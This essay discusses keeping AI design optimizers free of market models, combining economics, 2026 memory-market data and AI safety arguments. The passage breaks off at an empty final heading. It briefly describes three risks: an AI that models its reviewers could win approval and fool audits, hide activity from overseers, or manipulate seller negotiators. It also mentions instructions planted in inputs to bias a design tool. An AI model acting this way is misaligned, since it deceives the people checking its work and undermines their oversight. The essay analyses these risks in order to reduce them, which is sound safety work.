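# Keeping a design optimizer a price-taker: fixed quotes, market-share caps, splitting and human purchasing

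## Design optimizers, prices and the case against market models

A design optimizer is a computer system that searches for the design that scores best on stated goals, including cost. Engineers use such systems to size the beams of a bridge, lay out a chip or choose the equipment for a factory. The system calculates the cost of each candidate design by multiplying the quantity of each part by its price and adding up the results. This works well as long as prices don't change while the system chooses. A buyer whose orders are large enough to move prices can do better by predicting how sellers will respond. That prediction is a modest model of human behaviour, and some writers on AI safety would like powerful design systems to contain no such models.

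### A data centre from a parts list

A company that wants to build a data centre for running language models has to choose its memory, cooling and layout. Published studies cover each of these choices separately.

Peng, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Chiplet Cloud*, built an optimizer for the servers. What goes in is a list of prices and physical limits: $10,000 for a silicon wafer, $450 for a network connection, a defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre of silicon, at most one watt of heat per square millimetre of chip. The score is the total cost of buying and running the servers, divided by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). The wafer price enters that score through a formula:

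cost per chip = (wafer price ÷ chips per wafer + testing cost) ÷ yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. A large chip takes up more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect, so small chips are a better choice when silicon is expensive. But small chips hold less memory, and a system with many of them spends more time passing data between chips. The program runs a brute-force search over chip size, on-chip memory, chips per server and the way the language model is divided among the chips, which gives more than two million workable designs for each language model. For GPT-3, the cheapest design costs 16 cents per million tokens. It uses 96 servers with 136 chips each, and each chip measures 140 square millimetres and has about 226 megabytes of memory.

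A company that buys its memory from outside would have other entries on the list. According to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the processor, costs about $15 a gigabyte, roughly three times as much as the graphics memory on cheaper boards. It is worth the extra money when a model is generating an answer, because the processor has to read the whole model from memory for every token. Much of that bandwidth goes unused while the model is processing the question. How much of each kind to buy therefore depends on the workload and the two prices.

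*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (Jadhav, Nagaraju and Liu, 2026) examined the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 25 units that distribute coolant. It calculated the cost of all 611 ways of grouping those units into two to six loops, using a bill of materials for pipes and pumps and the site's electricity tariff. Two loops, of 14 and 11 units, cost the least, at $3.99 million over seven years. The four loops Oak Ridge built cost $100,000 more, almost all of it for pipe. If the operators fix a reliability requirement in advance, however, the four-loop plant is consistent with the best design, so the result depends on which criteria people set as goals and which they set as limits.

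Layout can work the same way. In an example from *AI-driven Thermal-aware Data Center Capacity Planning* (2026), a new workload could go into any of four cabinets. A trained model predicted the peak temperature for each within milliseconds and ranked the four in the same order as a full airflow simulation did.

The result is a design and a shopping list, whose quantities never feed back into the prices. In the formula of Peng and colleagues, a wafer costs $10,000 whether the winning design needs a hundred wafers or a million. They show how their results shift when inputs vary by 15 or 30 percent, which allows for an incorrect price but not for one that rises with the size of the order.

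In more recent systems, a language model may write the search problem itself. In *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026), a language model writes down the choices, constraints and cost for a chip and its software. A mathematical solver then does the searching, and separate checks test the result. Anyone can read the written formulation and see whether a price appears as a constant or as something that changes with the quantity bought.

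### What a price carries and what it leaves out

A single price summarizes a good deal of information about scarcity, sellers' costs and other buyers' demand. The market for DRAM, the working memory of computers, gave an extreme example in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports, using figures from the research firm Counterpoint, that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about four and a half times its earlier level. An optimizer with the new price list will shift towards designs that use less memory, without any representation of the AI boom or of who is buying the rest. Getting the price right matters most for memory, because TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that it makes up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending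 in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027.

The list also omits the reason for the scarcity, how long it will last and what a particular buyer would pay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) takes 15 percent off its hardware estimates because large purchasers of AI chips often negotiate a discount. *Memory as a Wasting Asset* (2026) deals with the uncertainty by using a low, a middle and a high price for each kind of memory, on the ground that a few sellers and their contracts set these prices. That is sensible, but none of the three prices changes with the buyer's own orders. This omission is harmless for most buyers but less so for OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme, which accounts for up to 40 percent of the world's DRAM output, according to reports cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

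Economists call a buyer or seller a price-taker if it treats prices as given when it decides how much to trade, and a price-maker if it counts the effect of its own trades on the price. Suppose a company is buying a million gigabytes of server memory at $15 a gigabyte, and buying another 100,000 would raise the price by ten cents. A price-taker would count the extra memory at $15 a gigabyte, while a price-maker would include the ten-cent increase on all 1.1 million gigabytes. That brings the cost of the extra memory to $16.10 a gigabyte, and the company may decide to redesign the servers instead.

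To make that calculation, the price-maker needs a market model, which is any representation of how prices or sellers respond to its own orders. A forecast that memory prices will rise next spring is not a market model if it doesn't account for the forecaster's own purchases.

### The case against human models

The reason for wanting a design optimizer to have no market model comes from a broader argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. They urge caution about building highly general AI systems around models of people. They chiefly mean models of what people prefer or approve of, but also models of other aspects of human thought and behaviour. A prediction of how a memory maker will respond to a large order belongs in that wider group.

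Their main concern is audits. For example, an AI system might design a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first run it on data from invented cities, and the plans look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan, because the system could not have aimed to look good. If it does model what people approve of, part of its search may have gone into winning approval, and the reviewers are poorly placed to notice because the system modelled their judgement. They compare this to a pupil who studies past tests instead of the subject.

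Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who throw out every suspicious design and keep debugging until one passes also unintentionally select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system rather than continually inside its search.

Bugs are the other large concern, because a faulty system's behaviour depends on what it knows. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the goal of a puzzle-solving system, the result is probably useless. The same mistake in a system with an accurate picture of what people value could set it working against them. A good psychological model also makes it much easier for a system to hide activity from overseers or exploit the mistakes they tend to make. The paper describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation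 in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also have doubts about avoiding human models. It is unclear how to specify a useful task without drawing on a model of what people want, and modelling people may be the best way to do some jobs well. Information about people also enters through the task itself, since a transit system, for example, is for human passengers. A price list carries such information too, because every figure on it results from people's choices. A price-taking optimizer therefore has information about people and lacks only information about how they would respond to the optimizer, which is a narrower restriction than Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

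Outsiders can also bias an AI design tool towards a particular supplier by planting instructions in its input, as *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) points out. This attack works even if the tool has no market model.

### STEM AI and two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. One weakness Hubinger sees is that a model that reasons only about engineering could still build another model that reasons about more. A design optimizer resembles a STEM AI, and prices are where the outside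 world enters its engineering problem.

Hubinger also distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. The second is whether the finished system does the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He regards performance as one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI, although he adds that solving problems such as protein folding could by itself bring enormous economic benefits. The balance looks similar for a price-taking design optimizer. Leaving out a market model should add little to the cost of training, and may even reduce it. The optimizer is at a disadvantage in performance if a rival that does predict sellers builds the same data centre for less money.

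Both works argue for an idea without reporting an experiment, and neither is evidence about the AI systems of 2026. Kumar and Garrabrant did suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. By that standard, the language model in Ding and Shang's system is a poor candidate for avoiding human models, even if the solver beside it is a better one.

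Mateusz's later *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025) sketches a similar idea, in which systems are strong in one domain and deliberately weak elsewhere. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and whose forbidden capabilities include good modelling of human psychology and social dynamics.

### How much of a human model is a supply curve?

An obvious objection is that a supply curve, the price sellers require at each total quantity bought, can be as simple as a straight line described by two numbers. It doesn't represent the sellers' beliefs or any weaknesses an optimizer could exploit, and an engineer might fairly compare it to the curve that relates a pump's pressure to its flow. Besides, the argument about audits concerns models of the people who check the work, and knowing that buying more copper raises its price by two percent doesn't help an optimizer fool a bridge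 inspector.

The objection seems right for a market with many small sellers who post prices and never learn who is buying. Banning market models there would give up some performance for very little safety. This changes when sellers start to respond to the specific buyer.

The memory market, for example, has three main suppliers, and a supplier that recognises a huge customer can set its price according to how much that customer needs the goods. The price then depends on what the supplier believes, so there is no fixed curve to learn. Much of the trade also happens by negotiation. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, describes AI and cloud companies signing supply agreements of three to five years. One supplier, SK hynix, varies the price, deposit and contract structure from customer to customer, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년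 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. A system that predicts such a price has to predict how a negotiator will behave, and to get a better price it has to change the negotiator's mind, perhaps by concealing how urgent the order is or by threatening to design the part out. Using a market model this way comes very close to the manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. If rival buyers see a large order coming and rush to buy first, a good model must also include their guesses about the optimizer.

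So the worry is less about the straight-line model itself than about the more detailed model of sellers it might become. A system that scores better whenever it predicts sellers better has an incentive to use more than two numbers. Removing that incentive is different from removing the knowledge.

### Four arrangements

Four arrangements might let a large design optimizer remain a price-taker. With fixed price quotes, sellers commit to a price for a stated quantity and period before the search begins, so the price holds whichever design is chosen. A cap on market share keeps the optimizer's orders to a small fraction of all trades, so they barely move the price. Splitting divides the decisions among many small optimizers, each of which treats the price as given. With human purchasing, the optimizer only designs, while people predict what sellers will do, bargain and place the orders.

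The two kinds of competitiveness and the motive for these arrangements come from AI safety writing, but the arrangements themselves come from other fields. Quotes and professional buyers come from ordinary purchasing, caps come from trading, and splitting draws on the economics of markets with many small participants. Kumar and Garrabrant propose none of them, and Hubinger's account of STEM AI doesn't include them either. Human purchasing does resemble one idea in the safety literature, the "tool AI" that Holden Karnofsky described in 2012, which recommends actions and leaves people to take them. Mateusz records a standard objection to tool AI, that in many domains a system that acts for itself is much more useful, so whoever controls the tool has an incentive to bend the rules.

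## When a buyer's own orders move the price

In the server memory example, the extra memory really cost the company $16.10 a gigabyte instead of the listed $15. How much this gap matters depends on how steeply the price rises and by how much the company would change its order in response. A model with two straight lines covers both effects.

### The buyer's line and the sellers' line

The marginal value of a good is what one more unit is worth to the buyer. It usually falls as the quantity grows, because a designer puts the first gigabytes of memory where they help most. In the model it falls steadily:

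marginal value = A − Bq

Here q is the quantity bought, A is the worth of the very first unit, and B is the drop in worth from each unit to the next. The supply curve rises just as steadily:

supply price = a + bq

When this buyer orders nothing, the price is *a*, and each unit it orders raises the price by *b*. All units sell at the same price, so a larger order makes every unit in it more expensive.

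Adding up the marginal values of q units gives a total worth of Aq − Bq²/2, and the bill is the price times the quantity, or (a + bq)q. The buyer's surplus is the difference:

surplus = (A − a)q − (B/2 + b)q²

Most of what follows depends on the ratio of the two slopes, r = b/B. If r is 0.1, each extra unit raises the price by a tenth as much as it lowers the value of the next unit. A worked example will use A = 200, a = 100, B = 1 and b = 0.5, so r is 0.5.

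### Three plans for the same purchase

An optimizer with an old price list treats the price as fixed at a. It adds units until their marginal value falls to a, at q = (A − a)/B, or 100 units in the example. Those units are worth 15,000 in total and would cost 10,000 at the old price, so the optimizer calculates a surplus of 5,000. But ordering 100 units raises the price to 150, so the buyer pays 15,000 and gets no surplus.

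Now suppose the list shows the price that the order will produce. The buyer still treats it as given and buys until A − Bq equals a + bq. The quantity is (A − a)/(B + b), which is 66.7 units at a price of 133.3, and the surplus is 2,222. Economists call this a price-taking equilibrium because the order the buyer places at the listed price results in that same price.

A price-maker buys less than a price-taker because each extra unit raises the price of the whole order. One more unit costs its own price, a + bq, plus b for each of the q units in the order, for a total of a + 2bq. The price-maker stops when the marginal value has fallen to that total, at q = (A − a)/(B + 2b). In the example, the buyer takes 50 units at 125 each, for a surplus of 2,500. Another unit would be worth 150 to the buyer, well above the price of 125, but it would add 25 to the bill for the other 50.

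| Plan | Quantity | Price | Worth of goods | Bill | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Price-taking equilibrium | 66.7 | 133.3 | 11,111 | 8,889 | 2,222 |
| Price-maker | 50 | 125 | 8,750 | 6,250 | 2,500 |

The old-price plan fails because its price is wrong. The equilibrium plan has the right price, and a better forecast of that price would not improve it at all. To gain the last 278, the buyer has to count its own effect on the price, which takes a market model. (The gain comes out of the sellers' profits, and they lose more than the buyer gains.)

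### How the loss grows with the buyer

The surplus formula is a parabola that peaks at the price-maker's quantity. A buyer who orders any other quantity loses a fraction of the maximum surplus equal to the square of the proportional error in quantity. For example, a buyer who orders 10 percent too much loses 1 percent of the maximum surplus, and one who orders 20 percent too much loses 4 percent.

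At the price-taking equilibrium, the buyer orders too much by a fraction r/(1 + r), so the loss is (r/(1 + r))². Under the old-price plan, the buyer orders too much by a fraction 2r, so the loss is 4r².

| r | Excess quantity at equilibrium | Loss at equilibrium | Loss with the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 400% |

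A loss of 400 percent means that the buyer is far worse off than if it had bought nothing. Dividing one formula by the other shows that, however large the buyer is, the loss at the equilibrium price is at most a quarter of the loss at the old price. The optimizer needs no market model to achieve this reduction, which is encouraging for the idea of keeping it a price-taker, but it remains unclear who or what would supply the equilibrium price.

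The ratio r also grows with the buyer's size. Suppose one data centre's marginal value falls with slope B. A company that builds n identical ones spreads each purchase over all of them, so its marginal value falls only 1/n as fast, and r is n times as large. If r is 0.01 for one data centre, it is 0.1 for ten and 1 for a hundred. For a small buyer, a tenfold increase in size raises the percentage loss about a hundredfold.

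Small buyers can ignore their own effect on the price because doing so leads them to buy only a few units too many, each worth almost what it costs. There is no threshold at which this stops being true. The loss at equilibrium reaches 1 percent of the surplus when r is about 0.11 and 5 percent when r is about 0.29. Whether either is tolerable depends on the money at stake, since 1 percent of a $10 billion surplus is $100 million. Bank and Kramkov (2018) make a similarly loose distinction for securities in *A model for a large investor trading at market indifference prices*. They accept models with fixed prices while trades are small enough for the market to absorb easily, and call for a model of price impact once trades involve a sizable part of the market.

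Two buyers with the same market share can have very different values of r, partly because b depends on the other buyers as well as on the sellers. When the price rises, some of the other buyers buy less, which leaves more for the large buyer. If their demand is flexible, b can be small even when the sellers cannot produce any more.

The buyer's own flexibility also matters, but in the opposite direction. If a server can use either of two kinds of memory at nearly the same total cost, a small rise in the price of one will move the whole order to the other. The marginal value of each kind then barely changes with the quantity bought, so B is close to zero and r is large even for a buyer with a modest share of the market. A good design optimizer finds such substitutes, so it may have a larger r than the engineers it replaces.

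The straight lines are a simplification. In financial markets, for instance, the price impact of an order grows more slowly than the order's size. The percentages in the table depend on the straight lines. A small buyer loses so little because the surplus curve is nearly flat around its top, which is true of any smooth surplus curve.

### Replanning at each new price

An optimizer without a market model might still reach the right price by trial and error. It plans at the old price, someone finds out what the plan would cost, and it plans again at the new price. In the example, the first plan, for 100 units, would raise the price to 150. At 150 the optimizer plans for only 50 units, which would lower the price to 125, and at 125 it plans for 75. The next plans are for 62.5 and 68.75 units, converging on the equilibrium of 66.7.

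The second plan, for 50 units, matches the price-maker's choice only because r happens to be 0.5. The procedure does not stop there, because at a price of 125 a price-taker would buy more.

In general, each plan follows from the one before it:

next q = (A − a)/B − r × (current q)

Each new plan therefore multiplies the gap from the equilibrium by r and reverses its sign. If r is below 1, the plans settle at the equilibrium. If r is exactly 1, they alternate between the same two quantities, and if it is above 1, the swings grow. With b = 1.2, for example, the equilibrium is 45.5 units. A plan for 50 leads to plans for 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9, and the swings keep growing until the optimizer alternates between buying 100 units and buying nothing.

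Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern the steps trace on a graph of the two lines. In the textbook version, farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price, and buyers adjust at once. This reverses the condition, so the market settles only if the supply curve is steeper than the demand curve.

Moving only part of the way to each new plan helps the process settle. If the optimizer goes halfway each time, the process settles for any r below 3, and smaller steps work for larger values. The optimizer needs no market model for this, but whoever sets the step size needs a rough idea of how large r could be. The process still ends at the price-taking equilibrium, with the loss shown in the table.

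All this assumes that the early plans are only inquiries. If each one is a real order, the buyer owns 100 units after the first round and can't get the money back by recalculating. Even with inquiries, the sellers who answer learn that a large order is coming.

### One refinery problem written two ways

Process engineers have written out both kinds of plan for the pooling problem, a standard design problem. A refinery buys crude oils with different sulphur contents, mixes some of them in shared tanks and blends the results into fuels that each have a sulphur limit. The problem is hard because the sulphur in a tank depends on everything that goes into it, and every fuel drawn from that tank gets the same mixture.

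Papageorgiou, Harwood and Trespalacios (2022), in *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition*, note that virtually all earlier work gives a single planner fixed prices for crude and fuel. The three researchers, all from ExxonMobil, put several refineries into one market instead and compare two versions of each refinery's goal. The price-taking version is

profit = price × own output − costs

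and the price-making version is

profit = (α − β × (own output + rivals' output)) × own output − costs

Here α is the price at which buyers would take nothing, and β is how much the price falls for each unit sold. The market model consists of these two numbers for each fuel and a figure for what the rivals produce. The tanks, flows and sulphur limits are the same in both versions. When a price-making refinery calculates the profit on one more unit, its own output counts twice, as b does in the price-maker's formula above. These refineries are sellers, so they gain by holding back output to keep the price up, while a large buyer gains by holding back orders to keep it down.

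In their worked example, two refineries sell a high-sulphur and a low-sulphur fuel. The price of the low-sulphur fuel is $23 minus four cents for every unit sold. One refinery can make it for $13 a unit from equal parts of two crudes. As a price-taker, it sells 200 units at $15 and earns $400. As a price-maker, it cuts its output to 125 units, which raises the price to $18. With a small gain on the other fuel, its profit is $637.50. The second refinery keeps the same plan, but its profit rises from $325 to $375 because its rival cut output. If β is zero, the price-taker and price-maker versions lead to the same plan.

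The slopes in this example are steep for refineries of that size, so the 59 percent gain is weak evidence about real refineries. The example does show how small a change turns one version into the other. Computing time is not an obstacle either, since a commercial solver took about 0.03 seconds on each version of this small case. In practice, α, β and the rivals' output are hard to know. Papageorgiou and colleagues assume that every refinery knows the demand for each fuel and treats its rivals' output as given. A real planner would have to estimate the demand and guess what the rivals will do, which means modeling other people's decisions.

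The price-taking version also needs the slopes, but it uses them in a central calculation rather than in each refinery's own plan. Each refinery plans with only a price, and the central calculation finds the price at which all the plans are consistent. Papageorgiou and colleagues do this by solving one large problem that contains every refinery and the demand for each fuel.

Sometimes no such price exists. In another of their examples, two price-taking refineries have identical costs. At $14 a unit, buyers want 225 units of the low-sulphur fuel, but each refinery would rather make either its full 200 units or only the other fuel. Whatever the two prices are, the refineries' preferred plans do not add up to what buyers want. At the best compromise, $10 for the high-sulphur fuel and $14 for the low-sulphur one, the refineries together earn $175 less than they would under their preferred plans.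 The shortfall drops to $100 with three refineries and disappears with four. This problem is likely in design work, where a company builds either two cooling loops or four and a small change in price can change the choice. The straight-line model does not show this problem because its buyer can always order slightly less.

Replanning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a popular method in which each refinery plans in turn against the others' latest plans, and warn that it may never converge. A market model also helps only if the search that uses it works. In one price-making case, two standard solvers stopped at a pair of plans that gave the second refinery about $162, although it could have earned $292 by changing its plan.

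### The memory market in 2025 and 2026

The memory market shows how steep a real supply curve can be. Worldwide DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures quoted in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). It reached $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *DRAM prices surge*, 2026), $154.7 billion in the second (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026) and $192.6 billion in the third (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). That is a rise of 365 percent in a year, close to Counterpoint's figure of 369 percent.

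钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) shows that the shipment growth of about 4 percent, which TechRadar reports alongside annual revenue growth of 369 percent, covers only one quarter. Using it for the whole year overstates the price rise, putting the average price at four and a half times its level a year earlier. Counterpoint expected DRAM output to grow by about 24 percent in 2026, according to SemiMedia. If shipments grew at that rate, the average price rose to a little under four times its year-earlier level. For the third quarter alone, revenue growth of 24.5 percent and shipment growth of 4 percent imply a price rise of roughly 20 percent.

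Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, allows a cleaner comparison because both yearly figures come from one source. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose by around 400 percent in a year while the amount of memory shipped rose by 14 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.4 times as high. Part of that increase came from a shift in sales towards expensive drives for data centres, which raises the average even if no single product costs more. But individual memory products also became much more expensive. TechRadar cites a contract price for one standard DRAM chip that rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

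These figures are strong evidence that supply is steep in the short run. If the year's change in flash memory were a movement along a single supply curve, a 10 percent price rise would increase the quantity supplied by less than 1 percent. The reason is that new factories take years to build. TrendForce expected manufacturers to rely mainly on improved production processes for extra output in 2026, because new cleanrooms take so long. A buyer who can order several years ahead faces a flatter curve, since sellers have time to build. So b, and therefore r, depends on how soon the buyer needs the goods.

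The curve itself also shifted, because better processes would have added some output at any price and manufacturers decide how much to release. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, says manufacturers are restricting shipments, and industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to fall by 30 to 50 percent over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. In Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), Choi calls the boom a supercycle of prices but not yet of volumes, and says buyers now care more about securing supply than about negotiating the price. In such a market, an optimizer with accurate prices can still choose a design whose parts the buyer can't get.

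None of this shows how far any single buyer moved the price. Measuring that would require one company's orders to change while everyone else's demand stayed the same, and in 2026 the large cloud companies all ordered more at once. TrendForce attributes the third-quarter rise in contract prices mainly to extra server memory orders from North American cloud companies, but it treats those companies as a group. It also noted early in the year that other customers followed the cloud companies in accepting higher prices to secure their own supply. An order from one large buyer can therefore raise the price by changing what other buyers are willing to pay, even before sellers run short.

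OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for a single buyer with a visible effect on memory prices. In October 2025 it announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix to supply memory for Stargate. A letter of intent normally commits neither side to a price or a quantity, so economists have little to compare with later prices. Reports attribute up to 40 percent of world output to Stargate, but that figure is an upper limit, not a record of deliveries. In a 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, though he later said his remarks were taken out of context. Two days after the interview appeared, he met about 50 Samsung executives, but TechRadar found no report of a supply deal from either company.

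A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a share that large could mean. Suppose total output is fixed for the moment, one company buys 40 percent of it, and the other buyers cut their purchases by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in price. If the company wants 10 percent more memory, the others have to give up 4 of their 60 percentage points, or nearly 7 percent of what they buy. That takes a price rise of about 13 percent, which the company also pays on everything it was already buying. Counting that increase, each extra gigabyte costs the company almost two and a half times the listed price. An optimizer using the listed price would count the extra memory at less than half its real cost and choose designs that use too much of it.

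That result depends on the assumption about the other buyers, and in 2026 some of them did cut back. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20 percent. TrendForce also reports that the manufacturers of these devices can absorb little more in memory costs. If they become quicker to cut their orders, a large buyer can get more memory for a smaller rise in price.

The same calculation assumes the company pays the new price on everything it buys, which is no longer true for much of the memory market. Long-term agreements now put price ceilings on nearly half of customers' purchase volume, according to TrendForce. Once the market price is above the ceiling, further rises don't change what the buyer pays for those units. In the worked example, a price-maker with 40 units already under contract at a fixed price would buy 60 in total instead of 50. As contracts cover more of its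 order, a price-maker gains less by holding back, and its best quantity moves towards the 66.7 units a price-taker would buy.

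## Fixed price quotes

Sellers who give firm quotes, meaning binding fixed prices, still respond to the size of the order, but they do so when deciding what to quote.

### From request to order

A purchasing team starts by asking sellers for quotes that state a price, a maximum quantity and an expiry date. Dell (2025), for example, quoted a school district in Huntsville, Texas, $97,912.93 on 27 May 2025, and the offer ran until 26 June. The team enters the price as a constant in the cost formula and the maximum quantity as a constraint. The search and any later steps, including the buyer's own approvals, must finish before the quotes expire. Once the optimizer has found a design, the team either orders the parts or lets the quotes lapse, collects new ones and runs the search again.

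Peng and colleagues' search produced more than two million workable server designs for each language model, and no purchasing team could get binding prices for all the parts that so many designs might need. A more realistic routine has two rounds. The optimizer first uses estimated prices to find a shortlist. The team then gets firm quotes for the parts in those designs, and the optimizer chooses among them at the quoted prices. A bad estimate in the first round can eliminate the best design before the team gets quotes for its parts.

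Asking several sellers for quotes can also make an order look bigger than it is. If three sellers each receive an enquiry about the same 100,000 gigabytes of memory, they may conclude that demand has risen by 300,000 gigabytes.

### Prices that only look fixed

Of the kinds of price that an optimizer might treat as equally constant, a list price is the least firm. Under Dell's *Consumer Terms of Sale*, Dell can change prices and limit quantities, and an order is only an offer to buy, which Dell doesn't accept until it sends notice that the product has shipped. List prices can also go out of date quickly. Lewis Silkin's *When hardware costs spike* (2026), a law firm's guide for technology buyers, gives the example of a 32-gigabyte memory kit that cost around £70 in September 2025 and £280 by December.

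A document headed "quote" may not fix the price. Under Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale*, which covers business customers, quoted prices are effective until they expire, but they can also change because of shortages or higher manufacturing costs. The buyer therefore can't rely on the price even before the expiry date. A quote is firm only if the seller must honor it even when later events make the seller regret it.

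Long-term supply agreements usually commit the buyer as well as the seller. They may fix a quantity and leave the price to a formula, or set a price ceiling. An optimizer can treat the agreed price as a constant only up to the agreed quantity.

A company can also set internal prices for planning. If managers tell every design team to count memory at $20 a gigabyte, the optimizer has a stable price, but no seller has agreed to sell at it. The company still pays the market price when it places its orders.

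### Who predicts the sellers?

In the straight-line model, the buyer's surplus is 2,222 at the price-taking equilibrium, where the price is 133.3, and 2,500 if the buyer acts as a price-maker. A dealer can offer the equilibrium price through a firm quote. Suppose the dealer quotes a price, waits for the optimizer's order and then buys the goods from the sellers. At a quote of 120, the optimizer would order 80 units, and the dealer would pay 140 for each and lose 1,600. At 140, the optimizer would order 60 units, which would cost the dealer 130 each, for a profit of 600. The dealer breaks even at 133.3, because the optimizer then orders 66.7 units, which also cost the dealer 133.3 each.

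| Quote | Order | Market price | Dealer's gain | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 140 | −1,600 | 3,200 |
| 133.3 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 0 | 2,222 |
| 140 | 60 | 130 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 166.7 | 33.3 | 116.7 | 1,667 | 556 |
| 125, for at most 50 units | 50 | 125 | 0 | 2,500 |

To find 133.3, the dealer needs the supply curve, which is the market model that the optimizer lacks. The dealer therefore has to do all the predicting that a price-maker would do, and also has to predict how much the optimizer will order at each price.

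Competition between dealers pushes the quote down to 133.3. A dealer without rivals would make the most profit by quoting 166.7, which leaves the buyer with a quarter of the surplus it gets at the equilibrium. Memory has three main suppliers, so a buyer can't assume it will be quoted the break-even price.

In the last row of the table, a quote of 125 for at most 50 units gives the buyer the full price-maker's surplus. Without the limit, the optimizer would order 75 units at that price. It still treats the price as a constant and does not model the reason for the limit. Whoever asked for 50 units had already calculated how much a price-maker would buy. A quantity limit can therefore recover all the surplus the optimizer loses by being a price-taker, provided that a person or another system with a market model chooses the limit.

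Whether this relocation improves safety depends on the risk in question. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits concerns the system whose designs people have to check, and predicting sellers no longer helps that system. But the dealer may use its own AI system to forecast the market and the customer, and modeling people is more useful for setting prices for hundreds of buyers than for designing cooling loops. Fixed quotes keep models of people out of the design optimizer but don't make them less common in the economy as a whole.

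### What the guarantee costs

A dealer who promises a price takes on the risk that its own costs will rise, and will want payment for that. If it needs an extra 10 per unit, the quote that covers its costs rises from 133.3 to 140. The increase is less than 10 because the optimizer orders less, which lowers the market price. The buyer's surplus falls from 2,222 to 1,800. Only part of that loss comes from leaving out the market model, since a price-maker who buys without a quote avoids the charge but carries the risk itself.

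The charge depends on how far prices might move before the quote expires. If the whole supply curve rises by 30 after the dealer has quoted 133.3, the optimizer still orders 66.7 units, which now cost the dealer 163.3 each, so the dealer loses 2,000. If the curve falls by 30 instead, the buyer can let the quote lapse and ask for a new one at 113.3. Because the dealer loses when prices rise but gains nothing when they fall, it has, in financial terms, given away an option. That option is worth more when prices are less predictable and when the quote lasts longer.

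An out-of-date price also distorts the design. When the curve rises by 30, a fresh quote would be 153.3 and the optimizer would plan for 46.7 units. With the old quote it plans for 66.7, so the design uses far too much of something that has become scarce. Compared with using the new price, the buyer gains 1,133 and the dealer loses 2,000. If the "dealer" is the buyer's own purchasing department and the price was only internal, the company bears both effects and loses 867.

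Dealers also make mistakes, and a strong optimizer makes those mistakes more expensive. Suppose a dealer is as likely to quote 10 too much as 10 too little. If it quotes 143.3, it sells 56.7 units and makes 850. If it quotes 123.3, it sells 76.7 units and loses 1,150. Its quotes are right on average, but it still loses an average of 150 because the optimizer orders more when the quote is too low. If the optimizer is better at finding substitutes, so that the marginal value falls half as steeply, the average loss rises to 400.

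Choosing among many parts has the same effect. If two interchangeable kinds of memory each cost 130 to supply, and each is equally likely to be quoted at 120 or 140, an engineer who always buys half of each pays 130 on average. An optimizer that always picks the cheaper one pays 125 on average, and with ten kinds to choose from it pays almost exactly 120. This happens even if the optimizer isn't designed to exploit sellers and has no information about errors in their quotes, because the lowest quote tends to be one that a seller has mistakenly set too low.

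Sellers who deal with such a customer will learn to charge more, quote for smaller quantities or reserve the right to change the price. If the prices were only estimates, the buyer would pay for the mistakes instead, and the chosen design would regularly cost more than the optimizer had calculated. Either way, the expense grows as the optimizer gets better at searching, which is awkward because the arrangement is meant to make powerful optimizers acceptable.

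### A table of prices and quantities

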